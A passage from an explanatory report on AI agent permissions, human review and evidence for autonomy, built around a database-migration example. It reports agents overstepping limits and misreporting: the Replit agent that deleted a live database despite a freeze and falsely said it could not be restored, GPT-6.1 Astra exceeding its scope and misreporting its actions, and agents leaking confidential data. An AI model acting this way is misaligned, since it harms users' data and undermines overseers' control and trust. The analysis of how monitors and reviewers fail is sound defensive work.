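
An intervention rate can also understate how much help a system needs if it leaves out tasks that people started themselves. Google's Duplex, an earlier system for booking restaurants by phone, needed a person to step in during 15% of the calls that the AI started. But people started roughly a quarter of all Duplex calls. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls, more than twice the rate for AI-started calls alone.

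Perplexity has acknowledged that people occasionally support its shopping agent, but hasn't said how often. A buyer comparing such products should ask suppliers to count every run in which anybody helped, including contractors and the supplier's own engineers. Otherwise, the agent's record may include work that the buyer's installation can't reproduce, or that the buyer will have to pay people to do.

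When Anthropic had Claude look for human involvement in other companies' agents, Claude sometimes made the opposite mistake and identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that people were involved in 73% of actions as an upper limit on what the records contain. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen after an agent's output leaves its systems, so the true share could be higher or lower.

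### From activity to results

If agents need less help, the organisations that use them should eventually produce more finished work at a lower cost. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for growing use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

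The survey can't show that agents have failed to improve. A firm may expand its use of agents long before it can reorganise the work around them, and a question about whether there is any effect can't detect that a small effect has grown. The growing share of firms scaling agents isn't evidence that agents need less help either, since a firm can add agents and reviewers together.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve quality or prepare for later releases, but some may be rework or still waiting for a person with time to review it.

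Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents have at least doubled what each researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The condition matters because an agent that writes twice as many lines to do the same job also doubles the measured output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

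The migration company faces the same problem if it counts converted records or completed stages. It would learn more by counting the customers whose invoices are still correct after a full billing cycle and dividing the total cost by that number. The total would include the cost of every hour staff spent helping the agent or repairing its work.

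## How do an agent's permissions limit the harm of its mistakes?

People watch an agent less closely once it needs little help, so the damage it can do depends mostly on its permissions. An agent's permission scope is the tools, data and actions that its credentials allow, and how long they allow them. Narrowing the scope rules out some mistakes and makes others easier to undo, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

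### How small risks add up

Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions does damage, for example by deleting customer records or sending them to the wrong person. A migration of about 100 actions has a 1% chance of including a damaging action. A firm that carries out fifty migrations, or 5,000 actions, has a 39% chance of at least one damaging action (1 − 0.9999^5,000).

| Actions | One in 1,000 does damage | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
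|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one migration) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (ten migrations) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 5,000 (fifty migrations) | 99% | 39% | 5% |

It isn't clear which column is realistic. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in benchmark runs, roughly one per thousand steps, mostly by 2025 models. Anthropic's monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions by the company's internal agents. At that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one blocked decision in 5,000. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from database work.

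The formula also treats actions as independent. If damaging actions cluster, as agents' other errors do, the 39% estimate is too high, but the expected number of damaging actions is still 0.5 per 5,000 actions.

Testing can hardly rule out damaging actions this rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 does damage, a tester would need to see about 30,000 actions in a row without damage, the equivalent of 300 migrations. Limiting the damage an action can do is usually more practical.

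The company can make damaging actions rarer, less severe, or easier to undo. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes records an average of once every 10,000 actions. Each deletion creates 400 hours of work if the records are permanently lost and four hours if somebody can restore them. Over 5,000 actions, the expected work is 200 hours without a backup and two hours with one. Without a backup, the agent would have to make this mistake 100 times less often to achieve the same reduction.

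A backup only helps if the agent can't delete it and somebody has tried restoring from it. It also can't undo a disclosure. If the agent emails customers' bank details outside the company, the severity depends on how many customers' details the agent was able to read.

### The parts of a permission

Under the principle of least privilege, a user, or a program acting for one, gets only the access needed for its assigned task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this principle among its standard security controls. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, applies it to language models in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The list attributes "excessive agency" to tools with too many functions, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval.

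| Part of the scope | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line that runs anything | A tool that runs only the conversion script |
| Data | Every table in the company | Customer tables without bank details |
| Reading and changing | Full rights to both databases | Read the old one, add records to the new one |
| Spending and time | No limits | $500 of computing, access for 24 hours |
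| Credentials | The administrator's own login | A separate login for each stage |
| Systems | One database for tests and live data | A disposable copy for tests |

Read-only access prevents deletions but not leaks. An agent that can read the customer table and send email can disclose everything in the table. The company should therefore consider permissions in combination. No stage of the migration requires the agent to send email, so it doesn't need an email tool.

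Limiting how many records an agent can change keeps a small mistake from causing widespread damage. Suppose staff typically change about 200 records while the main conversion is running. A limit of 500 changes in stage 9 lets the agent copy those changes over, but stops a faulty rule from overwriting all 400,000 customer records. An expiry time on the permission stops a forgotten process from changing records a week later.

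Separate credentials also make mistakes easier to trace. If the agent uses the administrator's login, it can do whatever the administrator can, and the database's log won't show whether the agent or the administrator made a change. If the agent has a separate login for each stage, the company can see which stage went wrong and withdraw that stage's access without interrupting anything else.

### Instructions and enforced limits

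If the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete records, the database will reject every deletion, whatever the model writes. An instruction not to delete anything only makes a deletion less likely, and even a small chance that the model ignores it adds up over a long project. OWASP therefore advises developers to have the connected systems check each request instead of relying on the model to decide what it is allowed to do.

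Instructions are still necessary because many rules are too subtle for a database to enforce. A database can block all deletions, but it can't determine whether two customers named J. Smith are the same person. If the agent's job includes merging duplicates, its permissions have to allow wrong merges as well as right ones. The company can make these mistakes reversible by keeping the original records and having the agent write its proposed merges to a list.

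Enforced limits can have gaps too. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI has disclosed cases in 2026 in which its agents accessed government websites and other outside systems when they shouldn't have. The administrator should therefore log in with the agent's credentials before the migration starts and try a few forbidden actions, such as deleting a test record or opening the billing system.

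### Access for each stage of the migration

| Stage | What the agent needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: list fields, find duplicates, map fields, write rules | Read a copy of the old database, write to its own folder | Any live system |
| 5–6: convert and compare a sample | Full rights in a test database | Any live system |
| 7: back up and convert everything | Start a backup, read the old database, add records to the new one | The right to alter or delete the backup |
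| 8: check totals | Read both databases | The right to change either |
| 9: copy over recent changes | Read the old database, add or update up to 500 records in the new one | The right to delete |
| 10: switch billing | Nothing, because the administrator does this | Billing access |
| 11: compare invoices | Read an exported copy of the invoices | The right to send or change invoices |
| 12: retire the old system | Nothing, because the administrator does this | The right to delete the old database |

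The agent needs write access to the new database only in stages 7 and 9, which make up about 16 of the roughly 100 actions. With a single login for the whole project, it would have that access throughout, including in stage 8, where it could make the totals agree by editing a balance.

These permissions wouldn't stop the agent from mapping the tax field wrongly, because they allow every action involved. But they keep the old database and the backup intact, so the company can recover once a test fails or someone notices the mistake.

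### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application on the platform. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had repeatedly told it to make no changes, including eleven times in capital letters.

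The freeze was only an instruction and did not restrict the agent's access. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, tests and live data. The access that let the agent experiment therefore also let it delete live records. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined previews and tests would share a database with live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, and he told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge such a claim in future. The consequences were also milder than the headlines suggested, since the application was a demo, although the data was real, according to heise online. But an owner who believed the agent's claim might have given up on recoverable data, so a company needs recovery instructions that don't come from the agent.

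Fortune also reports that the agent "admitted" to panicking after its queries returned no results. This admission is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such explanations the same way it generates its other answers, and this agent had just given a false answer about recovery.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduces that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." He announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to SaaStr, Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to documentation about it, and was adding a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing anything.

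According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. If someone deletes a live database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

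These measures, unlike a twelfth warning, would probably have prevented the deletion. SaaStr still doubts that the planning mode can enforce a code freeze. The protection also presumably covers only databases that Replit manages. If an application uses a stored login to reach an outside database, its owner would have to restrict that login.

### Twelve ordinary jobs

Agents can also do harm when they have permission for every action they take. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Three agents based on unnamed models did twelve routine jobs, such as preparing for new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight. Nobody tried to trick them into revealing data, although one simulated customer was pushy.

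Each institute designed six of the jobs and built its own test environment. Both then ran every agent ten times on each of the twelve jobs, for a total of 720 runs. An AI judge marked each run against yes-or-no criteria, some on whether the agent did the job correctly and others on whether it handled data safely.

No agent completed every job correctly and safely. The table shows the share of runs that met all the criteria, leaving out 17 that hit a length limit.

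| Agent | Singapore's jobs, tested in Singapore | Singapore's jobs, tested in Korea | Korea's jobs, tested in Singapore | Korea's jobs, tested in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every group, but missing one criterion was enough to fail a run. Agent B's score on the same six jobs fell from 58% to 35% when the test environment changed, so the results depended heavily on the environment. Agent B still had the best safety results in both environments, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the percentages. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the AI judge on 99% of criteria in Singapore and 96% in Korea.

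In one migration job, the agent had to move configuration files from a private code repository to a public one without copying the passwords, keys and server addresses they contained. In Korea's runs, agents A and B met every criterion for correctness, but no agent handled the data completely safely in more than 10% of runs. A test that checked only whether the new files worked would have passed nearly all of those runs.

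The institutes left sensitive and irrelevant data within the agents' reach to see what they would do with it. The results therefore show how well the models use broad access, and narrower access would have prevented some of the failures. In one job, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C did everything the job required but never handled the data completely safely, while agent B always handled it safely. If the database query had returned only the delivery status, none of the agents could have revealed a price from it.

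This solution doesn't work for every job. In another job, the agent sends details of the same customer to two business partners, and each partner may see only certain fields. The agent needs both sets of fields, so the company has to restrict the agent's messages instead, perhaps with a fixed form for each partner.

An agent can also appear safe because it did too little. One agent was supposed to summarise software issues and remove sensitive data but read only the issues' titles. The AI judge gave it credit for protecting the data, while the human reviewer thought the run hadn't tested this. Baek and colleagues excluded safety criteria that a run never got far enough to test. These made up as many as 19% of the criteria in one group. The migration company would face the same problem if it counted leaks without counting finished migrations.

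### Staying within scope as evidence of readiness

Since permissions are never perfect, a company also needs to know how often its agent tries to exceed them. OpenAI treated staying within permissions as a condition for release in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

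In OpenAI's internal safety tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking for the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also sometimes misreported what it had done, so its scope violations weren't the only reason OpenAI shelved it. Yet it had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so a benchmark that counted finished tasks might have ranked it above its predecessor.

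These news reports contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether a stricter harness would have been enough. But OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence that it takes scope seriously than a statement of principle would be.

The migration company can collect its own evidence by logging the requests that its databases refuse. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules in simulated customer service, and this log would add evidence about the company's own rules and systems. The agent's behavior after a refusal matters most. It may stop and ask, find another permitted way to do the work, or keep trying to get the same access. If it keeps trying, that is a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow, even if every attempt fails.

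This log should come from the databases, because an agent's own report may be wrong. In the test by Baek and colleagues, one agent told a customer about the confidential risk flags on their account, then stated that it had not revealed them. Another claimed to have seen a flight confirmation that had never appeared on screen, and added the flights to a calendar.

### The cost of narrow access

Narrow permissions also block useful work. Suppose they block six legitimate actions per migration, and the administrator needs ten minutes to review each one. Over fifty migrations, that is 300 requests and 50 hours of work. If damage is permanent and the expected loss is 200 hours, the restrictions need to prevent a quarter of that loss to make up for the review time. If somebody can restore the records, the expected loss is only two hours, so the reviews take far more time than the restrictions could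 save.

Requiring approval also delays work, since an agent that needs it at 6 p.m. may do nothing until morning. If requests come too often, the administrator may start approving them without reading them.

Too little access can also cause mistakes. If an agent can't see closed accounts, for example, it won't recognize a former customer who returns, and it will create a duplicate account. An agent that treats every refusal as final may also fail to finish work it could have completed by another permitted route. Digital Trends reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

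The company can save much of this time by giving the agent broad rights where mistakes do little harm. In stages 1 to 6, the agent works on copies, so the administrator can let it change or delete anything there, as long as it can't send the data elsewhere. The strict limits on writing then apply only to the 16 or so actions in stages 7 and 9. If the databases block legitimate actions there at the same rate as before, the administrator will get about one request per migration instead of six. Across fifty migrations, handling these requests will take about eight hours instead of 50.

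## When does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

The migration agent's permissions allow it to map the tax field wrongly, so somebody has to notice the mistake. A reviewer can notice it only if the evidence on screen would look different when the work is wrong, and noticing helps only while the company can still undo the result. Many approval prompts look the same whether the work is right or wrong. In two recent experiments, people supervising agents stopped 14% of dangerous commands and fixed 39% of hidden defects in code.

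### Five arrangements

Suppose the company has fifty larger migrations to do, each with 200 steps. An administrator who spends 20 seconds reading each step would need about 56 hours to read them all (50 × 200 × 20 seconds). The table compares this with four other arrangements. Its times assume ten minutes per plan, five checkpoints of five minutes each per run, one five-minute question per 100 steps, and an audit that covers every step of ten runs.

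| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can catch | What the reviewer may miss | Time for 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command, before it runs | A plainly dangerous command | A wrong assumption behind an ordinary command | 56 hours |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a missing backup | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | 8 hours |
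| Checkpoints between stages | The output of a stage and its test results | A wrong result, before later stages use it | Damage during the stage, faults the tests don't show | 21 hours |
| Review on request | A case that the agent or a monitor has flagged | Problems that the agent or monitor recognises | Confident mistakes | 8 hours |
| Audit afterwards | The full record and the final result | Any mistake that left a trace | Mistakes in runs outside the sample | 11 hours |

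Most of these reviewers would miss the wrong tax field. An administrator who approves each action sees only a command that saves a file. Someone reviewing the plan sees "map each old field to a new one", which is correct. The agent doesn't ask for help, because it hasn't detected its mistake. An auditor might find the error in the invoices, but only after customers have received them. A specialist at a checkpoint can read the map itself, which contains the error.

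*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that a person who approves a plan can't catch a wrong value in a later command. It adds that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, it has notified the person but given them no control. Review that happens only when the agent asks for it also depends on the agent being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which was rarely the case in the Princeton experiment.

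Developers mostly review an agent's work after it is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they seldom watched agents work and relied on quick scans, which missed subtle errors in long, complex tasks.

### The arithmetic of checkpoints

An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes 37% of its runs without an error. Now suppose a reviewer checks the work after every 20 steps, and the agent redoes any segment that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer never rejects a good segment. The chance that a segment is free of errors is

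q = 0.99^20 = 0.8179

If the reviewer catches a share c of faulty segments, an attempt at a segment ends in a correct result with probability q, in an accepted fault with probability (1 − q)(1 − c), and otherwise in another attempt. The chance that an accepted segment is correct is therefore

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

If a reviewer catches 90% of faulty segments, the probability that an accepted segment is correct is 0.8179 / (0.8179 + 0.0182) = 0.9782, and all five segments are correct in 0.9782^5, or 90%, of runs. If the reviewer catches 30%, the probability for each accepted segment falls to 0.8652, and all five are correct in 48% of runs.

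The number of checkpoints matters much less than how good the reviewer is.

| Checkpoints | Error-free runs, 90% of faults caught | Error-free runs, 30% caught | Average steps worked, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 100 |
| 1, at the end | 85% | 45% | 233 |
| 5 | 90% | 48% | 120 |
| 20 | 90% | 49% | 105 |

Extra checkpoints mainly save work, because the agent has less to redo after each rejection. But they can also let more errors through by tiring the reviewer. If twenty checks per run lower the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 70%, only 74% of runs end without an error, fewer than with a single careful review at the end.

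The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is optimistic, because an agent that misunderstood the tax field will probably misunderstand it again unless the reviewer explains what was wrong. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a missed fault at a later checkpoint, which is pessimistic.

### Placing checkpoints before irreversible steps

A rejected segment can be redone only if nothing in it is permanent. Suppose the last of 20 steps deletes the old records. If the reviewer checks the segment after that step, there is a 17% chance that the agent has deleted the records after making a mistake in one of the first 19 steps (1 − 0.99^19). If the same reviewer checks just before the deletion, which takes no longer, and catches 90% of faulty segments, that chance falls to 2%.

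For the migration, five checkpoints might be:

- **After stage 3**, a specialist reads the field map, since every later stage depends on it.
- **After stage 6**, the specialist compares test invoices from the converted sample with the originals.
- **During stage 7**, the administrator restores some records from the new backup before the agent converts everything.
- **After stage 9**, the administrator checks the totals and a random sample of recent changes before switching billing.
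- **After stage 11**, someone in finance accepts the invoices before the administrator retires the old system.

These review points are unevenly spaced because the harm from a missed error rises sharply at some stages and hardly at all at others. The company can also make some steps less final. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution where possible. For example, the new system could produce a month of invoices without sending them, so that staff could fix an error in stage 11 with a few hours of work instead of having to apologize to a few thousand customers.

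### Approving every action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them too, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

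The testers may have been careless because they were working in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most prompts. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

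Users rejected plans far more often, 39% of the time. Plans come up less often and are written in plain language, so people may well read them more closely. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, because a user can reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want.

Commands are also hard to judge from an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files, and judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script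 contains, which even an attentive user can't check without opening the script.

Asking a human reviewer more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Routine questions from the second monitor, which most people think is safer, use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch the one dangerous action. Attackers could exploit this limit on attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

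### When the work looks finished

Reviewers do better with finished work than with a stream of prompts, but they still miss many mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

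Reviewers found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. At that rate, five checkpoints would raise the share of error-free runs in the earlier example from 37% to 53%. In 79% of the failures, reviewers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't assume that a confident reviewer has checked the right thing.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by task than by skill, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single catch rate applies to all work.

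A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Results improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the increase suggests that reviewers should find out what they missed.

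A better display of the agent's work may not help reviewers much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held two.

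The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The migration agent's process would look reasonable too. Its account of the field map would explain why it chose the tax field, but a reviewer would discover that the choice was wrong by comparing two invoices.

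### When agents produce more than people can read

These experiments gave reviewers one piece of work at a time. At a company where agents speed up everyone's output, reviewers also face a growing queue. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes it part of the product.)

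After ten months, the company's output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI, since output also rose for other reasons. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

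| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers wrote about as many comments as before and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Yet the share of pull requests merged stayed flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

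A flat merge rate is almost no evidence of the quality of review, because the rate would stay high even if reviewers approved everything without reading it. The revert rate is better evidence, because developers should eventually have to undo some of the merged code if a lot of it is bad. But like the reversal rate for field maps, it leaves out faults that nobody notices or that would take too much work to undo. Suppose 5% of merged changes are faulty and developers revert one in five of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If weaker review lets the faulty share rise to 8%, but developers revert only one in eight of those, the revert rate is still 1%.

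The flat rates could also be good news. Agents may have started to write better code, or the AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch. Human comments may also have been more often about style than about faults. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and they point out that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. Their data also end in April 2026, soon after AI-written changes became the great majority, so slower problems may not have had time to appear.

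To measure how well review catches mistakes, the company would have to know where some of them are. It could plant mistakes in a random sample of changes, without telling the reviewers which, count how many they find, and then remove the ones they missed. The migration company could do the same by putting a few wrong entries in a field map on a test copy.

Public records show limited review elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of some 33,600 agent-written pull requests to popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests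 with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

### Can models do the reviewing?

Automatic reviewers are good at stopping obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands in its study (937 of 1,053), and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they blocked only six that it let through. Adding their reviews to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

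The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands over to a person. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 40 of the 10,000 steps in the fifty migrations, a much smaller burden than 10,000 prompts.

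The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

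Finding an ordinary mistake in a long run is much harder than spotting a dangerous command. Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models the records of failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. When answers within three steps of the mistake were counted, the best results were 49% and 54%. A model could therefore narrow a run of about 30 steps to seven for a person to read, but those seven would not include the mistake about half the time.

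On terminal runs, the best judge was only slightly better at telling whether a run contained a mistake than a rule that flags every run. It scored 88% on F1, a measure that combines the share of faulty runs it flags with the share of its flags that are right. Flagging every run would have scored 86%, because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. On software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty ones but also, by the paper's counts, about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but flagged only 32% of the faulty runs.

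False alarms waste time and can add errors, because the agent may make a new mistake each time it redoes a good segment. If a judge with GPT-5.5's rates on software runs were the only reviewer at the five checkpoints, the agent would take about 250 steps on average instead of 120, and only 65% of runs would end without an error. This assumes the judge would do as well on 20-step segments as on whole runs.

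A smaller model with the right training may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on about 1,900 of their labelled runs. They report that it locates mistakes more accurately than the frontier judges. They also used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at a task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | Chosen by Scout |
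|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

Scout's gain is substantial on terminal tasks, which supplied most of its training runs. On software tasks, it beats Gemini 3 Flash by only three tasks out of 500. Scout also raised success on biological data analysis from 50.1% to 53.2%, though its training data included none of that work, so some of the skill carries over.

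Choosing among finished attempts, like retrying a failed one, works only if no attempt makes a permanent change. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could stop an agent at its first mistake, but they haven't tested it on runs in progress. Scout also isn't a safety monitor, because its training labels often count unsafe actions as correct steps. It might choose a run that finished the migration but deleted the backup.

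## How much evidence should come before an agent is given more autonomy?

Reviewing an agent's work takes time, so the company will want to review less once the agent has a good record. The necessary length of that record depends on how much harm a failure would do. A few dozen clean runs can justify unattended work that the company can undo, but no practical trial can justify unattended work in which one rare failure would be ruinous.

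### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the bound is just under 1%. After 60 it is just under 5%, and after ten it is still 26%.

An agent's failure rate has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. A longer trial can allow for one failure, since one failure in 473 runs also supports a rate below 1%. But the company has to choose the length of the trial beforehand and count every attempt. If it tries five versions of an agent that each fail 1% of the time,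 there is a 22% chance that at least one gets through all 300 runs without a failure.

The bound also covers only failures someone would notice. If the company's checks catch 39% of faults, as reviewers did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 300 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

The number of clean runs the company needs depends on how many hours each unattended run saves (S) and how many each failure loses (C). Leaving the agent alone saves time overall if its failure rate is below S/C, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3C/S clean runs. Suppose the company now also migrates ten client databases a month and saves ten hours on each one it leaves unattended.

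| Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at ten a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 25% | 12 | 5 weeks |
| 400 hours | 2.5% | 120 | 1 year |
| 4,000 hours | 0.25% | 1,200 | 10 years |

Reducing the damage a failure does therefore reduces the evidence needed in the same proportion. If a backup makes a wrong deletion 100 times less damaging, the agent needs only one-hundredth as many clean runs.

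### Why 300 runs may count as far fewer

If the 300 clean runs were single stages of the migration, a 1% failure rate per stage would mean an 11% failure rate over twelve stages (1 − 0.99^12). The company would need about 3,600 clean stages to support a failure rate below 1% for whole migrations. This assumes that the agent handles a stage as well in a long run as it does on its own, even though its inputs in a long run may contain its own earlier mistakes.

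Related tasks also count for less than their number. Suppose the company runs whole migrations, but ten times on each of 30 clients' databases. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

Effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per database, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same database, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

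| Correlation | Effective runs out of 300 | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Results from repeated runs of the same task are probably highly correlated, since GPT-5's results near its horizon depended mostly on the task. A record with no failures can't show how strong the correlation is, because every run has the same result whether or not the runs are correlated. The company has to estimate the correlation from earlier practice runs that include some failures.

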